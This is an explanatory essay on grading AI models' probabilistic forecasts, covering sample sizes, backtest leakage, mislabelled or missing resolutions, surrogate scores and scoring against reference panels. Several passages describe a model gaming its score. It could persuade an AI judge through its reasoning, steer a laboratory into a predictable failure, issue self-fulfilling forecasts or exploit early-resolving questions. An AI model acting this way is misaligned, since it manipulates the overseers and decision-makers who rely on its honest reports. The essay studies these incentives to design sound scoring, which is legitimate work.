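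Rising weights seem wrong for grading an AI model's advice. Soon after it gets the answer, the laboratory decides whether to start its research programme, so the first forecast matters most. Schuler and colleagues consider a similar objection and reply that early forecasts that are right by luck will not be right consistently. That is true, but a grader can deal with luck by asking more questions. A grader can also easily avoid the silent days, since it can ask a model for a forecast on any date. I expect most graders of advice would do best to score only the first forecast.

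### How many questions a comparison needs

To compare two models, the grader scores them on the same questions and subtracts one model's loss from the other's on each question. Let d be the true average gap and s the standard deviation of these differences. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, the grader needs about

n = (2.8 s/d)²

independent questions. This is a simple case of the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives for comparing language models. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.84, which sets the 80% chance of detection.

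For the earlier comparison between reports of 30% and 10%, d is 0.04 and s is about 0.18, so the grader needs about 165 questions. With the 84 questions that the earlier rule of thumb gives, the grader would detect the gap only about half the time.

Good models are much closer together than that. Assuming s is 0.10, if the true gap is 0.004, the grader needs (2.8 × 0.10/0.004)² = 70² = 4,900 questions. The assumed s may be too high for models that make similar forecasts. FutureSearch reports that in one comparison its own system beat the best single-model agent by 0.010, with a confidence interval of about ±0.003 on 1,810 questions. If that is a 95% interval, s was about 0.065.

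| True gap in Brier loss | Questions needed if s = 0.065 | Questions needed if s = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 83 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 331 | 784 |
| 0.004 | 2,070 | 4,900 |
| 0.001 | 33,124 | 78,400 |

Human tournaments resolve questions slowly by this standard. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* puts the Good Judgment Project's total at about 500 resolved questions in four years. At that rate, 4,900 questions would take about 39 years.

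The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that ignoring the overlap made the standard error three times too small. The test was only as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in forecasting, where a model in September 2024 has to forecast US politics in 2025 and many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A model that treats its guess about the winner as certain will do either very well or very badly, and if developers test many such models, a lucky one is likely to top the ranking.

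They illustrate this with a hidden coin that decides whether a series of flips will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster gives heads 50% every time and has an average Brier loss of 0.25. A gambler who always says 67% averages 0.22 if the series favors heads and 0.33 if it favors tails. Over a long series, the gambler therefore beats the honest forecaster half the time, and adding more flips doesn't change this. The grader needs a new toss of the hidden coin, which in practice means questions from a different period.

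### Replaying the past

Thousands of questions have already resolved, so a grader can avoid the wait by using those. A backtest tries to recover the forecast that a model would have made before the outcome. For a replication that a laboratory published in June 2026, the grader would:

1. Pick a date before the outcome, such as 1 March 2026, and treat it as today.
2. Pick a model whose training data ends before that date.
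3. Give the model an archive of pages from before 1 March, and block access to anything newer.
4. Record the model's probability and score it immediately against the published result.

FutureSearch built its benchmark Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3) this way. The company also sells forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in how its own system ranks. An early version of the benchmark had 1,907 questions, each with a frozen collection of tens of thousands of web pages. A model reads dozens of these pages before forecasting, at a cost of about $1 per question. A full run costs about $2,000 but produces scores within hours.

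In one comparison, nine AI agents forecast the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The outcomes separated 22 of the 36 possible pairs. Claude Opus 5 was clearly ahead, but the next four agents had Brier losses within 0.004 of one another, and the outcomes could not put them in order. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since with an s of 0.065, 1,430 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.0048. (A measure of how well each agent's own forecasts fit together, which uses no outcomes, separated 26 pairs.)

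BTF-3 has since grown to 2,386 questions, including some about quantities. FutureSearch's newer results page covers a partly different set of nine agents. Scoring against outcomes distinguishes 29 of the 36 pairs but still does not establish the order of the agents in third, fourth and fifth place. A backtest of this size can show that a new generation of models is better, but it may not show a developer whether a small change helped.

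A team that keeps adjusting its system against one benchmark may also fit that benchmark's quirks, so FutureSearch treats live tournaments as the final test. Its system ranks first on BTF-3, second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament for bots, and 19th of 506 on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard. These results are reasonable support for the backtest. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) adds to that support, since it found that the benchmark's first edition gave results comparable to live forecasting. But that paper also comes from FutureSearch, and Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page takes its scores from the company.

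Other backtests have a weaker record. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), most claims that bots match the best human forecasters came from backtests, and large live tests had not reliably reproduced those results. Live results have since moved closer to those claims. In the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, FutureSearch's system outscored the third-placed human.

### How answers leak into a backtest

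A backtest is useful only if the model has no information about the outcome. Paleka and colleagues found several ways published backtests violate this condition.

A backtest question can reveal its own answer if its deadline hasn't passed. Suppose a grader in 2027 runs a backtest with the replication question, "Will a laboratory replicate this finding by the end of 2029?" A backtest needs a known answer, and the question can't resolve "no" until the deadline, so the finding must already have replicated. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another were trivial for this reason. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. Keeping just the questions that resolved early would also bias the sample.

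Questions written from old news articles have a related problem, since news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset, without giving it any news. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no answers right, where guessing would get 50%. The same approach got only 55% on Metaculus questions.

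Search engines leak answers too. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages relevant to 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using a filter meant to exclude anything newer than the question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question's date, and for 41% at least one page directly revealed the answer. One page about North Korean missiles dated from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. Other old articles had sidebars with new headlines.

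To measure the effect of leaks, they gave an AI model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its average Brier loss was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained major leaks. They had chosen questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, so leaks would probably improve the score less in an average backtest.

A frozen archive prevents this. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) built one from 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments and let models read only those written before a chosen date. Searching it improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine models on 216 prediction-market questions. But the paper kept only questions that its automated check rated as strongly covered, and that rating depended partly on how well earlier posts supported the eventual answer. Searching would probably help less on questions chosen without knowing the outcome.

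### When the model already knows

An archive controls what a model can look up, but not what it learned in training. The cutoff dates that developers publish for their models' training data are approximate. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It might have inferred the date from earlier reports, but they still recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff.

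Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models did better on questions that had resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of that gap. The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier loss of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen.

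Some of that difference may be legitimate. A model with newer training data knows more about the situation leading up to an event, even if it has never seen the outcome. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by as much as 0.061 relative to human forecasts. This gap could only come from the models having more recent knowledge of the events leading up to the older questions, although auditors usually take such a gap as a sign of leakage.

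Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate the two effects, however many questions there are, so an auditor needs outside information. One option is a comparison model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge goes stale at the same rate. Another is a reliable cutoff date, because background knowledge should fade gradually while memorized outcomes stop abruptly at the cutoff.

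Even partial leakage can distort a score badly. Suppose a model would give the finding a 30% chance of replicating if nothing had leaked, but leaked hints move its forecast halfway to the true answer. If the finding fails to replicate, the model reports 15%, and its squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.0225. That is three quarters of the reduction it would get from knowing the answer. More generally, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)².

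This concern applies to BTF-3's top single-model agent, Claude Opus 5, because its training data runs to May 2026 and the questions start from dates in late April and May. FutureSearch asked the model about five events from that May, including the Kentucky Derby, and it got all five wrong. Its lead over models with older training data was also no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff. The model probably had not memorized the outcomes, but FutureSearch accepts that more recent background knowledge may have helped it.

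### Why this fails for ten-year questions

A backtest needs an outcome that falls after the model's training data ends but before today. That window is already short, and Paleka and colleagues note that it is shrinking as developers use newer data and replace models sooner. A ten-year question cannot fit inside it. The model would have to forecast from ten years ago for the answer to be available now, but every leading model has learned about the decade since. FutureSearch concludes that grading a leading model's ten-year forecasts means waiting ten years.

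A partial exception is to train new models only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, so a grader could score ten-year forecasts from the 2013 model today. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses a much earlier cutoff. But the DatedGPT models have only 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest model in the other yearly series has 4 billion. They are far less capable than leading models, so their ten-year record would be poor evidence about a leading model's. Whoever chooses the questions would also know how the decade turned out, and their choices could give away answers.

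Results from short backtests may not carry over to longer horizons either. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 with two sets of software tools. The two versions tied on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days one had a Brier loss of 0.154 and the other about 0.144. That difference could be due to chance, since FutureSearch made many comparisons and this one had a p-value of 0.03. If it is real, doubling the horizon was enough to change which version a developer should choose.

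## Correcting for wrong, selective or missing resolutions

Wrong or missing resolutions can change which forecast earns the best score. The grader can often correct for this with simple arithmetic, but only if they know how the errors or gaps arise.

### A judge who makes mistakes

A model scored against a judge's verdicts does best by predicting the verdict, as in the earlier example of a judge who wrongly said "yes" to 20% of the findings that would fail (the false-yes rate, e0). Suppose an AI judge makes that mistake and also says "no" to 5% of the findings that would replicate (the false-no rate, e1). For a model that gives the finding a 30% chance, the best report is then

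0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.425.

The grader could accept such reports and convert them back. A "yes" has probability e0 + q(1 − e0 − e1), so a report of 42.5% implies an estimate of (0.425 − 0.20)/0.75 = 30%. But this assumes that the model's report accounts for the judge's mistakes. If the model reports its 30% estimate unadjusted, the conversion lowers it to 13%.

A surrogate score puts the correction into the loss instead, so the model doesn't need to know anything about the judge. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) borrows the idea from machine learning, where researchers often have to train on mislabelled data. Let S(p,1) = (1 − p)² and S(p,0) = p² be the Brier losses when the true answer is yes and no. Let φ(p,1) and φ(p,0) be the losses that the grader will charge when the judge says yes and no. The grader wants the average charge to equal the true Brier loss, whatever the truth is:

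if the truth is yes: (1 − e1)φ(p,1) + e1φ(p,0) = S(p,1)

if the truth is no: e0φ(p,1) + (1 − e0)φ(p,0) = S(p,0).

Multiplying the first equation by (1 − e0) and the second by e1, then subtracting, removes φ(p,0). The other unknown follows in the same way, which gives

φ(p,1) = [(1 − e0)S(p,1) − e1S(p,0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

φ(p,0) = [(1 − e1)S(p,0) − e0S(p,1)] / (1 − e0 − e1).

The expected penalty equals the expected Brier loss, so forecasters again do best by reporting honestly. The same formulas work if S is replaced by the log score or any other strictly proper score.

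| Report | Expected Brier loss against the verdict | Surrogate loss if the judge says yes | Surrogate loss if the judge says no | Expected surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.260 | 0.517 | −0.017 | 0.210 |
| 0.425 | 0.244 | 0.341 | 0.141 | 0.226 |

A single surrogate loss can be negative and means little by itself. The correction also adds noise, because it multiplies the difference between the two losses by 1/(1 − e0 − e1), here 4/3. The earlier comparison between reports of 30% and 10% needs about 340 questions with this judge's verdicts, up from about 165 with true outcomes.

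The noise grows without limit as e0 + e1 approaches 1. At exactly 1, the judge answers "yes" equally often whether or not the finding would replicate, so its verdicts contain no information about replication. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) therefore excludes that case.

### When the error rates are wrong

Surrogate scores depend on the grader knowing e0 and e1. Suppose the grader uses 0.20 for the false-yes rate but it is really 0.35. The model then does best by reporting 44%, which is better than the 53% it would report with no correction but still far from 30%.

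To measure the judge's error rates, the grader can run it on questions with known answers. A precise estimate requires many such questions. With 50 findings that are known to have failed, an estimated false-yes rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The known cases may also be easier to judge than the unresolved ones, since people have managed to settle them.

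The problem is more serious if the judge's mistakes depend on how persuasive the answer is. Suppose the judge reads the model's reasoning before ruling, and the model argues convincingly against the finding. The judge now wrongly rejects half of the findings that would replicate and wrongly accepts only 5% of those that would fail, while the grader still uses the old error rates. The model can then report 0% and expect a loss of −0.02, which is better than the average of zero for a forecaster who knew every answer in advance and didn't influence the judge.

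This can happen without anyone intending it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, ordinary training on human approval made people accept more wrong outputs, so error rates measured before training would have been out of date afterwards. Graders can reduce the risk by showing the judge the question and the evidence but not the answer, and by measuring the error rates again after training. They should also measure error rates separately by topic, or they could miss a blind spot like the one Yue and Vance found for the capitals of former states.

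### When one answer is more likely to be recorded

Now suppose every recorded outcome is correct, but laboratories are more likely to publish successful replications than failed ones. Questions resolve for 90% of the findings that would replicate (r1 = 0.9) and 30% of those that would fail (r0 = 0.3). The grader drops the unresolved questions.

Among 1,000 findings that each have a 30% chance of replicating, about 300 would replicate, and 270 of those would resolve. About 700 would fail, and 210 of those would resolve. So 270 of the 480 recorded outcomes would be "yes", and the model would score best by reporting 56.25%.

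Weighting repairs this. If the grader divides the loss on each "yes" by r1 and the loss on each "no" by r0, the 270 successes count as 300 and the 210 failures count as 700, which restores the original mix. The expected loss on one question becomes

q × r1 × (1 − p)²/r1 + (1 − q) × r0 × p²/r0 = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is the ordinary expected Brier loss. Unresolved questions add nothing to the total, and the grader divides that total by the number of questions asked, not by the number that resolved.

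The grader can't work out r1 and r0 from the resolved questions alone. The grader would see the same 270 successes and 210 failures if 790 of the findings would replicate but only 34% of those had been resolved, along with every finding that would fail. To tell these cases apart, the grader has to follow up some of the unresolved questions, for example by paying laboratories to test a random sample of them.

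A grader who can afford that could also choose the questions at random from the start. If the grader picks 5% of the findings at random and pays for a replication of each, a finding that would fail is as likely to resolve as one that would succeed. The two resolution rates then cancel, so the best report is 30% without any weighting. But the selection must not depend on the forecast. If the grader audits only forecasts above 50%, a model can avoid every loss by never going above 50%. The laboratories also have to finish the studies they start, since abandoning the disappointing ones would bring the bias back.

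No weighting helps if one answer can never be observed. A whistleblower may reveal that a company hid a safety problem, but no event will show that it hid none. Then r0 is zero, every recorded outcome is "yes", and the best report is 100%. The grader's only option is to treat the absence of a revelation as a fallible "no". If 90% of hidden problems are eventually revealed, this "no" has error rates e0 = 0 and e1 = 0.1, and the surrogate score applies. But the grader would have to get the 90% from another source, because problems that stay hidden look the same in the record as problems that never existed.

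### The early-resolution trap

An outcome can also be unobservable for a while. Suppose a grader asks 100 questions in January, each about whether a different event will happen by the end of the year. Each event has a 30% chance of happening, and the ones that do happen are spread evenly over the year. As with Metaculus's Moon question, a question can't resolve "no" before the deadline, so the 7 or 8 questions that resolve by the end of March all resolve "yes".

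| Forecast given to every question | Average Brier loss on questions resolved by the end of March | Average Brier loss on all 100 at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.70 |

A developer who compared models in April would choose the one that predicts everything will happen. For questions about whether something will last, such as a ceasefire, the bias instead favors models that predict failure, because only failures resolve early.

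The remedy is to group questions by deadline and score each group only after its deadline has passed. If the developer needs a result in April, the model can also forecast in January whether each event will happen by the end of March. Each of these forecasts should be 7.5%, and the grader can then score all 100 questions in April, counting the 92 or 93 events that haven't happened as "no" for the shorter period.

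A forecaster can extend this to every date by giving the probability that the event will have happened by then. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier loss on "Has it happened by date s?" over all dates s. If observation stops before the event happens, the grader can't compute the terms for later dates.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, tested ways of scoring forecasts when some outcomes are not yet known, using 10,000 simulated products that lasted six months on average. The best of their five invented forecasters knew most of what determined each product's lifetime and used it correctly. Another had the same information but predicted failures too early. When they scored only the products that had failed within four months, about 21% of the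 total, the forecaster that predicted failures too early got a lower (better) average loss than the best forecaster, 0.237 against 0.315.

Statisticians have devised several scores for data that are cut off in this way, but Waghmare and Ziegel report that two of them, the survival-CRPS and the integrated Brier score, are improper. The survival-CRPS scores the whole forecast, including dates after the cut-off, if the event has happened by then, but only the part up to the cut-off if it hasn't.

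Taggart and colleagues solve this by stopping the sum at the cut-off for every product, whether or not it has failed. With a six-month cut-off, the best forecaster then beats the pessimist by 0.232 to 0.275. A version of the log score is also proper. It uses the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual date if the event happened before the cut-off, and otherwise the total probability they gave to all later dates.

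Even a proper score tests forecasts only over the period before the cut-off. In the same simulation, a well-informed optimist beat an unbiased forecaster with less information at six months (0.380 to 0.440, where lower is better) but narrowly lost at twelve (0.943 to 0.920). Taggart and colleagues also prove that no score can reward honest reports of the average waiting time when observation is cut off, because the average depends on how long after the cut-off the remaining events happen. Medians don't have this problem, so a grader should ask for the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened.

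### Three thousand claims and 37 outcomes

Replication Markets, a project that began in 2019, had to reward forecasts, most of which would never resolve. It was part of SCORE, a US Defense Department programme to estimate how credible published findings in the social and behavioural sciences are. Participants forecast whether 3,000 claims would replicate. Other teams were to directly replicate only about 100 of the claims, without telling the market organizers which ones (Gordon 2021, *Estimating credibility of science claims*).

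Each monthly round covered about 300 claims, with a week of surveys and then two weeks of trading. In this random audit, traders bought "yes" or "no" shares in a claim, and both kinds paid nothing if no one tried to replicate it. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, point out that traders who can guess which studies will be selected may put all their effort into those. Dividing each payoff by the claim's chance of selection removes this incentive, as long as every claim has some chance.

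Scaling doesn't make the payoff arrive sooner. Replications would take at least a year, and the market prizes, about $9,000 per round, could not be paid until the end of the project. For the surveys, the organizers therefore used surrogate scores, which replace the judge with other participants' forecasts and estimate error rates from those same forecasts. This let them pay $160 for every batch of ten claims as soon as the round's market had closed. The pandemic delayed the replications, and Gordon finished the thesis without any outcomes to check the forecasts against.

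Liu and colleagues report that participation rose after they began paying the monthly prizes. But the prizes also gave people a reason to exaggerate, as Metaculus's do, because only the top four forecasters in each batch won one. In a separate experiment on art prices, where the true answers were known, the surrogate scores were similar to the real Brier scores. Liu and colleagues also found that survey forecasts weighted by surrogate score agreed closely with market prices, but this is weaker evidence because many of the same people probably supplied both.

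*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts with 37 high-powered replications and finds that Replication Markets classified about 27 of them (73%) correctly. Guessing would get about half right, since the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of the 164 papers that SCORE tried to replicate held up. Markets also classified 73% of 104 claims correctly in four earlier projects, where laboratories replicated every claim. Rewarding traders on a small share of the claims therefore doesn't seem to have harmed the forecasts much, although with 37 outcomes the margin of error is about 14 points either way. If studies that were cheap to replicate were more likely to be among the 37, the result is also weaker evidence about expensive ones.

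None of this shows that the surrogate scores picked the right winners. Only 37 claims were replicated, so at least 260 of the roughly 300 batches had no replicated claims, and no one can check their prizes against outcomes.

A later contest had far fewer missing outcomes because it used claims from a replication project. According to the Center for Open Science, 41 of the 46 claims in its third round had completed replications. Having real outcomes also made it possible to see that none of the ten teams in the first round beat a constant forecast of 50%.

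### When AI models choose which answers people check

Random audits are slow when an expert needs days to check one answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, used AI models to choose which answers experts should check. They collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and had several models attempt them. A validator built from OpenAI's o3 model then checked each answer repeatedly for relevance, factual or logical errors, and overall correctness. People reviewed only the answers that passed every stage.

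At least one answer passed for 144 of the 500 questions. People had checked answers to 91 of those questions and found correct answers to 10. o3-pro had the most answers pass, with 75. People checked 46 of them and accepted four.

The 11% figure applies only to the checked answers, which Nie and colleagues warn lean towards wrong ones because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than to confirm that it is right. Of the 144 questions with answers that passed, the share with a correct one would be 7% if all 53 unchecked questions had wrong answers and 44% if they all had correct ones.

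Nobody checked the answers that the o3 validator rejected, so we don't know how many of them were correct. On a set of very hard exam questions with known answers, the same validator passed only 34% of the correct answers, and 31% of the answers it passed were correct. A stricter combination of two models passed 25% of the correct answers, and 40% of the answers it passed were correct. If the o3 validator behaves the same way on unsolved questions, it rejects about two correct answers for every correct answer it passes.

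Weighting can't correct for the rejected answers, because they had no chance of being checked. The experts would also need to check a random sample of them, most of which would be wrong. For o3-pro, combining the figures above suggests that about 3% of its rejected answers were correct, so an expert would read more than 30, on average, to find one.

The validator's mistakes also depended on the answers. It often missed invented references, which can make a wrong answer look well supported. Simpler validators overrated answers from their own developer's models, and changing the validator changed the ranking of the models being tested. The repeated checks removed most of this bias, but a grader who applied a surrogate score to verdicts like these would still need separate error rates for each model. All of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would solve more of the questions,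 but the gaps in the record would remain as long as a validator filters the answers people see.

### Branches not taken

Other outcomes are missing because of a decision. Suppose a laboratory can run only one of two projects. It uses a model to forecast each project's chance of success and runs the one with the higher forecast. The model estimates a 50% chance for project A and 5% for project B. If it reports those estimates, the laboratory runs A, and the model's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it reports 0% for A and 5% for B, the laboratory runs B, and the expected loss falls to 0.0475.

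The model got a good Brier score by steering the laboratory into an almost certain failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe this as a general problem. An adviser scored on its forecast for the action it recommends gains by recommending actions with predictable results, whether or not those results are good.

One solution is to leave the choice partly to chance. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) shows that strictly proper scores exist when every action has some chance of being taken, and that they involve dividing by that chance. The laboratory could run the favoured project with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%, then divide the Brier loss by the probability of whichever project it ran. The model's expected loss is then the sum of its Brier losses on both projects, whichever one the laboratory favours. Honest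 reports give an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.0475, or about 0.30, and reporting 0% for A raises it to about 0.55. But the loss is multiplied by 20 whenever the laboratory runs the worse project, and few laboratories would accept a 5% chance of spending a two-year programme on that project.

If the laboratory always follows the forecasts, no score can be strictly proper for both projects. It can still reward honest advice about the project it runs, by giving the adviser a stake in the result. For a project that either succeeds or fails, one of Chen and Kash's rules amounts to this loss:

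loss = (p − y)² − y.

This is the Brier loss, minus 1 if the project succeeds. If the project's true chance of success is q, the expected loss is (p − q)² − q². The adviser therefore does best by recommending the project with the highest q and reporting that q honestly. Project A now has an expected loss of −0.25 and project B of −0.0025, so the model does better by recommending A.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule for recommendations works this way, by giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. They also prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected value. If the laboratory also rewarded accuracy about something else it might want to know, such as the chance of one particular accident, the model would again have a reason to favour predictable projects.

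### Conditional forecasts and causes

Honest conditional forecasts can mislead the person making the decision. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, consider two questions about COVID-19: how many Americans will die if the government mandates masks, and how many if it doesn't. The difference between the two answers is not just the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is severe. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may therefore expect more deaths with a mandate than without one.

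A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose severe and mild waves are equally likely, and the government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones.

| | Deaths with a mandate | Deaths without a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe wave | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Mild wave | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Correct conditional forecast | 430,000 | 280,000 |

The mandate saves lives in both kinds of wave, yet the correct forecasts make it appear to kill 150,000 people. A proper score can't reveal this, because both forecasts accurately answer the questions asked. The replication question has the same weakness if it is annulled when nobody attempts the study. If laboratories mostly attempt to replicate findings they already doubt, the chance of success given an attempt is lower than the chance for findings in general.

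Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to suppose that the government imposes the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Policymakers need an answer to that question, but it can't resolve, so the researchers score forecasters against one another's forecasts. Randomizing the decision, where possible, solves the problem more directly. If a lottery decides which regions have a mandate, having one isn't evidence of how severe the local epidemic is.

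### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even when a question has no condition attached, a published forecast can change the outcome by influencing people's decisions. Suppose laboratories take less care over a replication they expect to fail, so its chance of success is 15% plus half the published forecast. The only accurate forecast is then 30%, since 15% + 15% = 30%, and its expected Brier loss is 0.21. But if the model forecasts 0%, the chance of success falls to 15% and the expected loss is 0.15. The model gets a better score from a forecast that is 15 points too low, because publishing it makes the outcome more predictable.

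In other cases, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose a funder pays for a careful attempt only if the forecast is at least 50%, and the funding raises the chance of success from 10% to 80%. Forecasts of 10% and 80% are then both accurate, but the 10% forecast has the better expected Brier score (0.09 against 0.16, where lower is better).

Chen and Kash mention a related problem that Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied, in which forecasters can influence the outcome they are predicting. For example, employees who bet on when their company will launch a product may be able to delay the launch. Shi and colleagues designed scores that don't reward forecasters for interfering in this way.

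A simpler protection is to hide the forecast from anyone who could act on it, but then the laboratory gets no advice. As a compromise, the grader could seal a random tenth of the forecasts until their questions resolve, and score only those. If the model can't tell which forecasts will be sealed, its best strategy is to report the chance of replication when nobody has seen the forecast, which may differ from the chance once the laboratory has read it.

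## Scoring against other forecasters when no outcome is available

A grader who doesn't know the outcome can still compare a forecast with other people's forecasts. This gives an interim score as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question will never resolve. But it rewards forecasters for predicting one another, which is the same as predicting the truth only under certain conditions.

### Distance from a reference forecast

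Suppose a grader asks a model whether the finding will replicate, and also obtains a reference forecast x, such as the average forecast of a panel of scientists. The grader puts x into the Brier score in place of the outcome, so the loss is (p − x)². The model doesn't know x when it reports p. If it expects x to be m on average, then

expected loss = (p − m)² + variance of x.

The model can't change the variance, so its best report is m, the forecast it expects from the panel.

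With a real outcome, m always equals the model's belief q, because an outcome that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has mean q. When x is a reference forecast, m equals q only if x is unbiased given everything the model knows. The panel doesn't have to be right on any particular question. If a model believes the probability is 30% and thinks the panel is equally likely to say 10% or 50%, its best report is still 30%.

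The condition fails when a forecaster knows something the panel doesn't. Suppose an expert has seen an unpublished pilot study in which the effect appeared again, and now gives the finding an 80% chance of replicating. The panel hasn't seen the pilot, so the expert expects it to say 40%. The expert's best report is then 40%, because an honest report would add (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16 to the expected loss. The grader never learns about the pilot, which was the best reason to ask this expert. (The surrogate scores in Replication Markets also used other people's forecasts, but corrected for their estimated error rates.)

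Reference forecasts are less noisy than outcomes. The earlier comparison between reports of 30% and 10% needed about 165 questions with real outcomes. If the reference forecasts average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about eight questions are enough. But if they average less than 20%, the 10% report scores better because it is closer to them, and adding questions only makes the grader more confident in the wrong model.

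### A test on tournament data

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) proved that scoring a forecast by its squared distance from a reference is strictly proper exactly when the reference is unbiased. They then tried to build a nearly unbiased reference by pushing the average forecast m away from 50% with the formula m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), which turns 70% into 84% and 30% into 16%.

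Pushing the average forecast away from 50% corrects for its being too cautious when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time, and two people each flip it once in private. Someone who sees heads should give the next flip a 68% chance of heads. If both people report 68%, they both saw heads, and the two flips together imply about 76%. If they had both watched the same flip, 68% would be right and the push would be a mistake. A panel of AI models that have all read the same abstract is closer to the second case, so pushing its average from 30% to 16% could bias the reference.

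To test the method, Witkowski and colleagues used a year of data from the Good Judgment Project, covering 426 forecasters and 98 questions. They found 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they repeatedly drew two separate sets of 30 questions. They scored one set against real outcomes to identify the better forecaster, then checked whether the same person scored better on the other set. This happened 71% of the time when they scored the second set against outcomes and 65% of the time when they scored it against the reference.

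Thirty outcomes are not always enough to identify the better forecaster. If a set of 30 identifies the better one with probability c, two sets agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². An agreement rate of 0.71 gives c ≈ 0.82. The same reasoning implies that the reference picked the better forecaster about 73% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues put this at 89% of what real outcomes achieve. Guessing would be right half the time, so the reference provided about 72% of the improvement over guessing that real outcomes provide.

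With four or fewer questions, scoring against the reference did slightly better than scoring against the outcomes, probably because the reference was less noisy. With more questions, it fell behind and seemed to be levelling off, as it would if the reference were biased.

This is a good result for a score that needs no outcomes, but it depended on the crowd being accurate. The adjusted average was one of the tournament's most accurate simple ways of combining forecasts, so forecasts close to it were usually close to the truth. A forecaster who was much better than the crowd would have lost points for every well-founded disagreement with it. The participants also weren't competing on this score, so the test doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had been.

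### Paying people to predict a panel

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive created by reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters know in advance that their score will depend on how close their forecasts are to those of a separate group with a strong record. In June 2021, 1,284 people took part in an online experiment with ten questions about the end of that month, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups, each with five prizes of $100.

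| Group | Who won the prizes | Median error, main measure | Median error, second measure | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Those closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Control | People drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |

Errors are standardized so that zero is the control group's average error and one unit is one standard deviation of that group's errors. Lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raise its average. The 17 superforecasters on the panel had a median error of −0.87 on the main measure.

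The main measure is the squared error of each person's middle estimate. On this measure, the reciprocal group was clearly more accurate than the control group and about as accurate as the Brier group (p = 0.40). However, an experiment of this size would probably not have detected a difference between the reciprocal and Brier groups even if reciprocal scoring had given only half of the Brier group's advantage over the control group.

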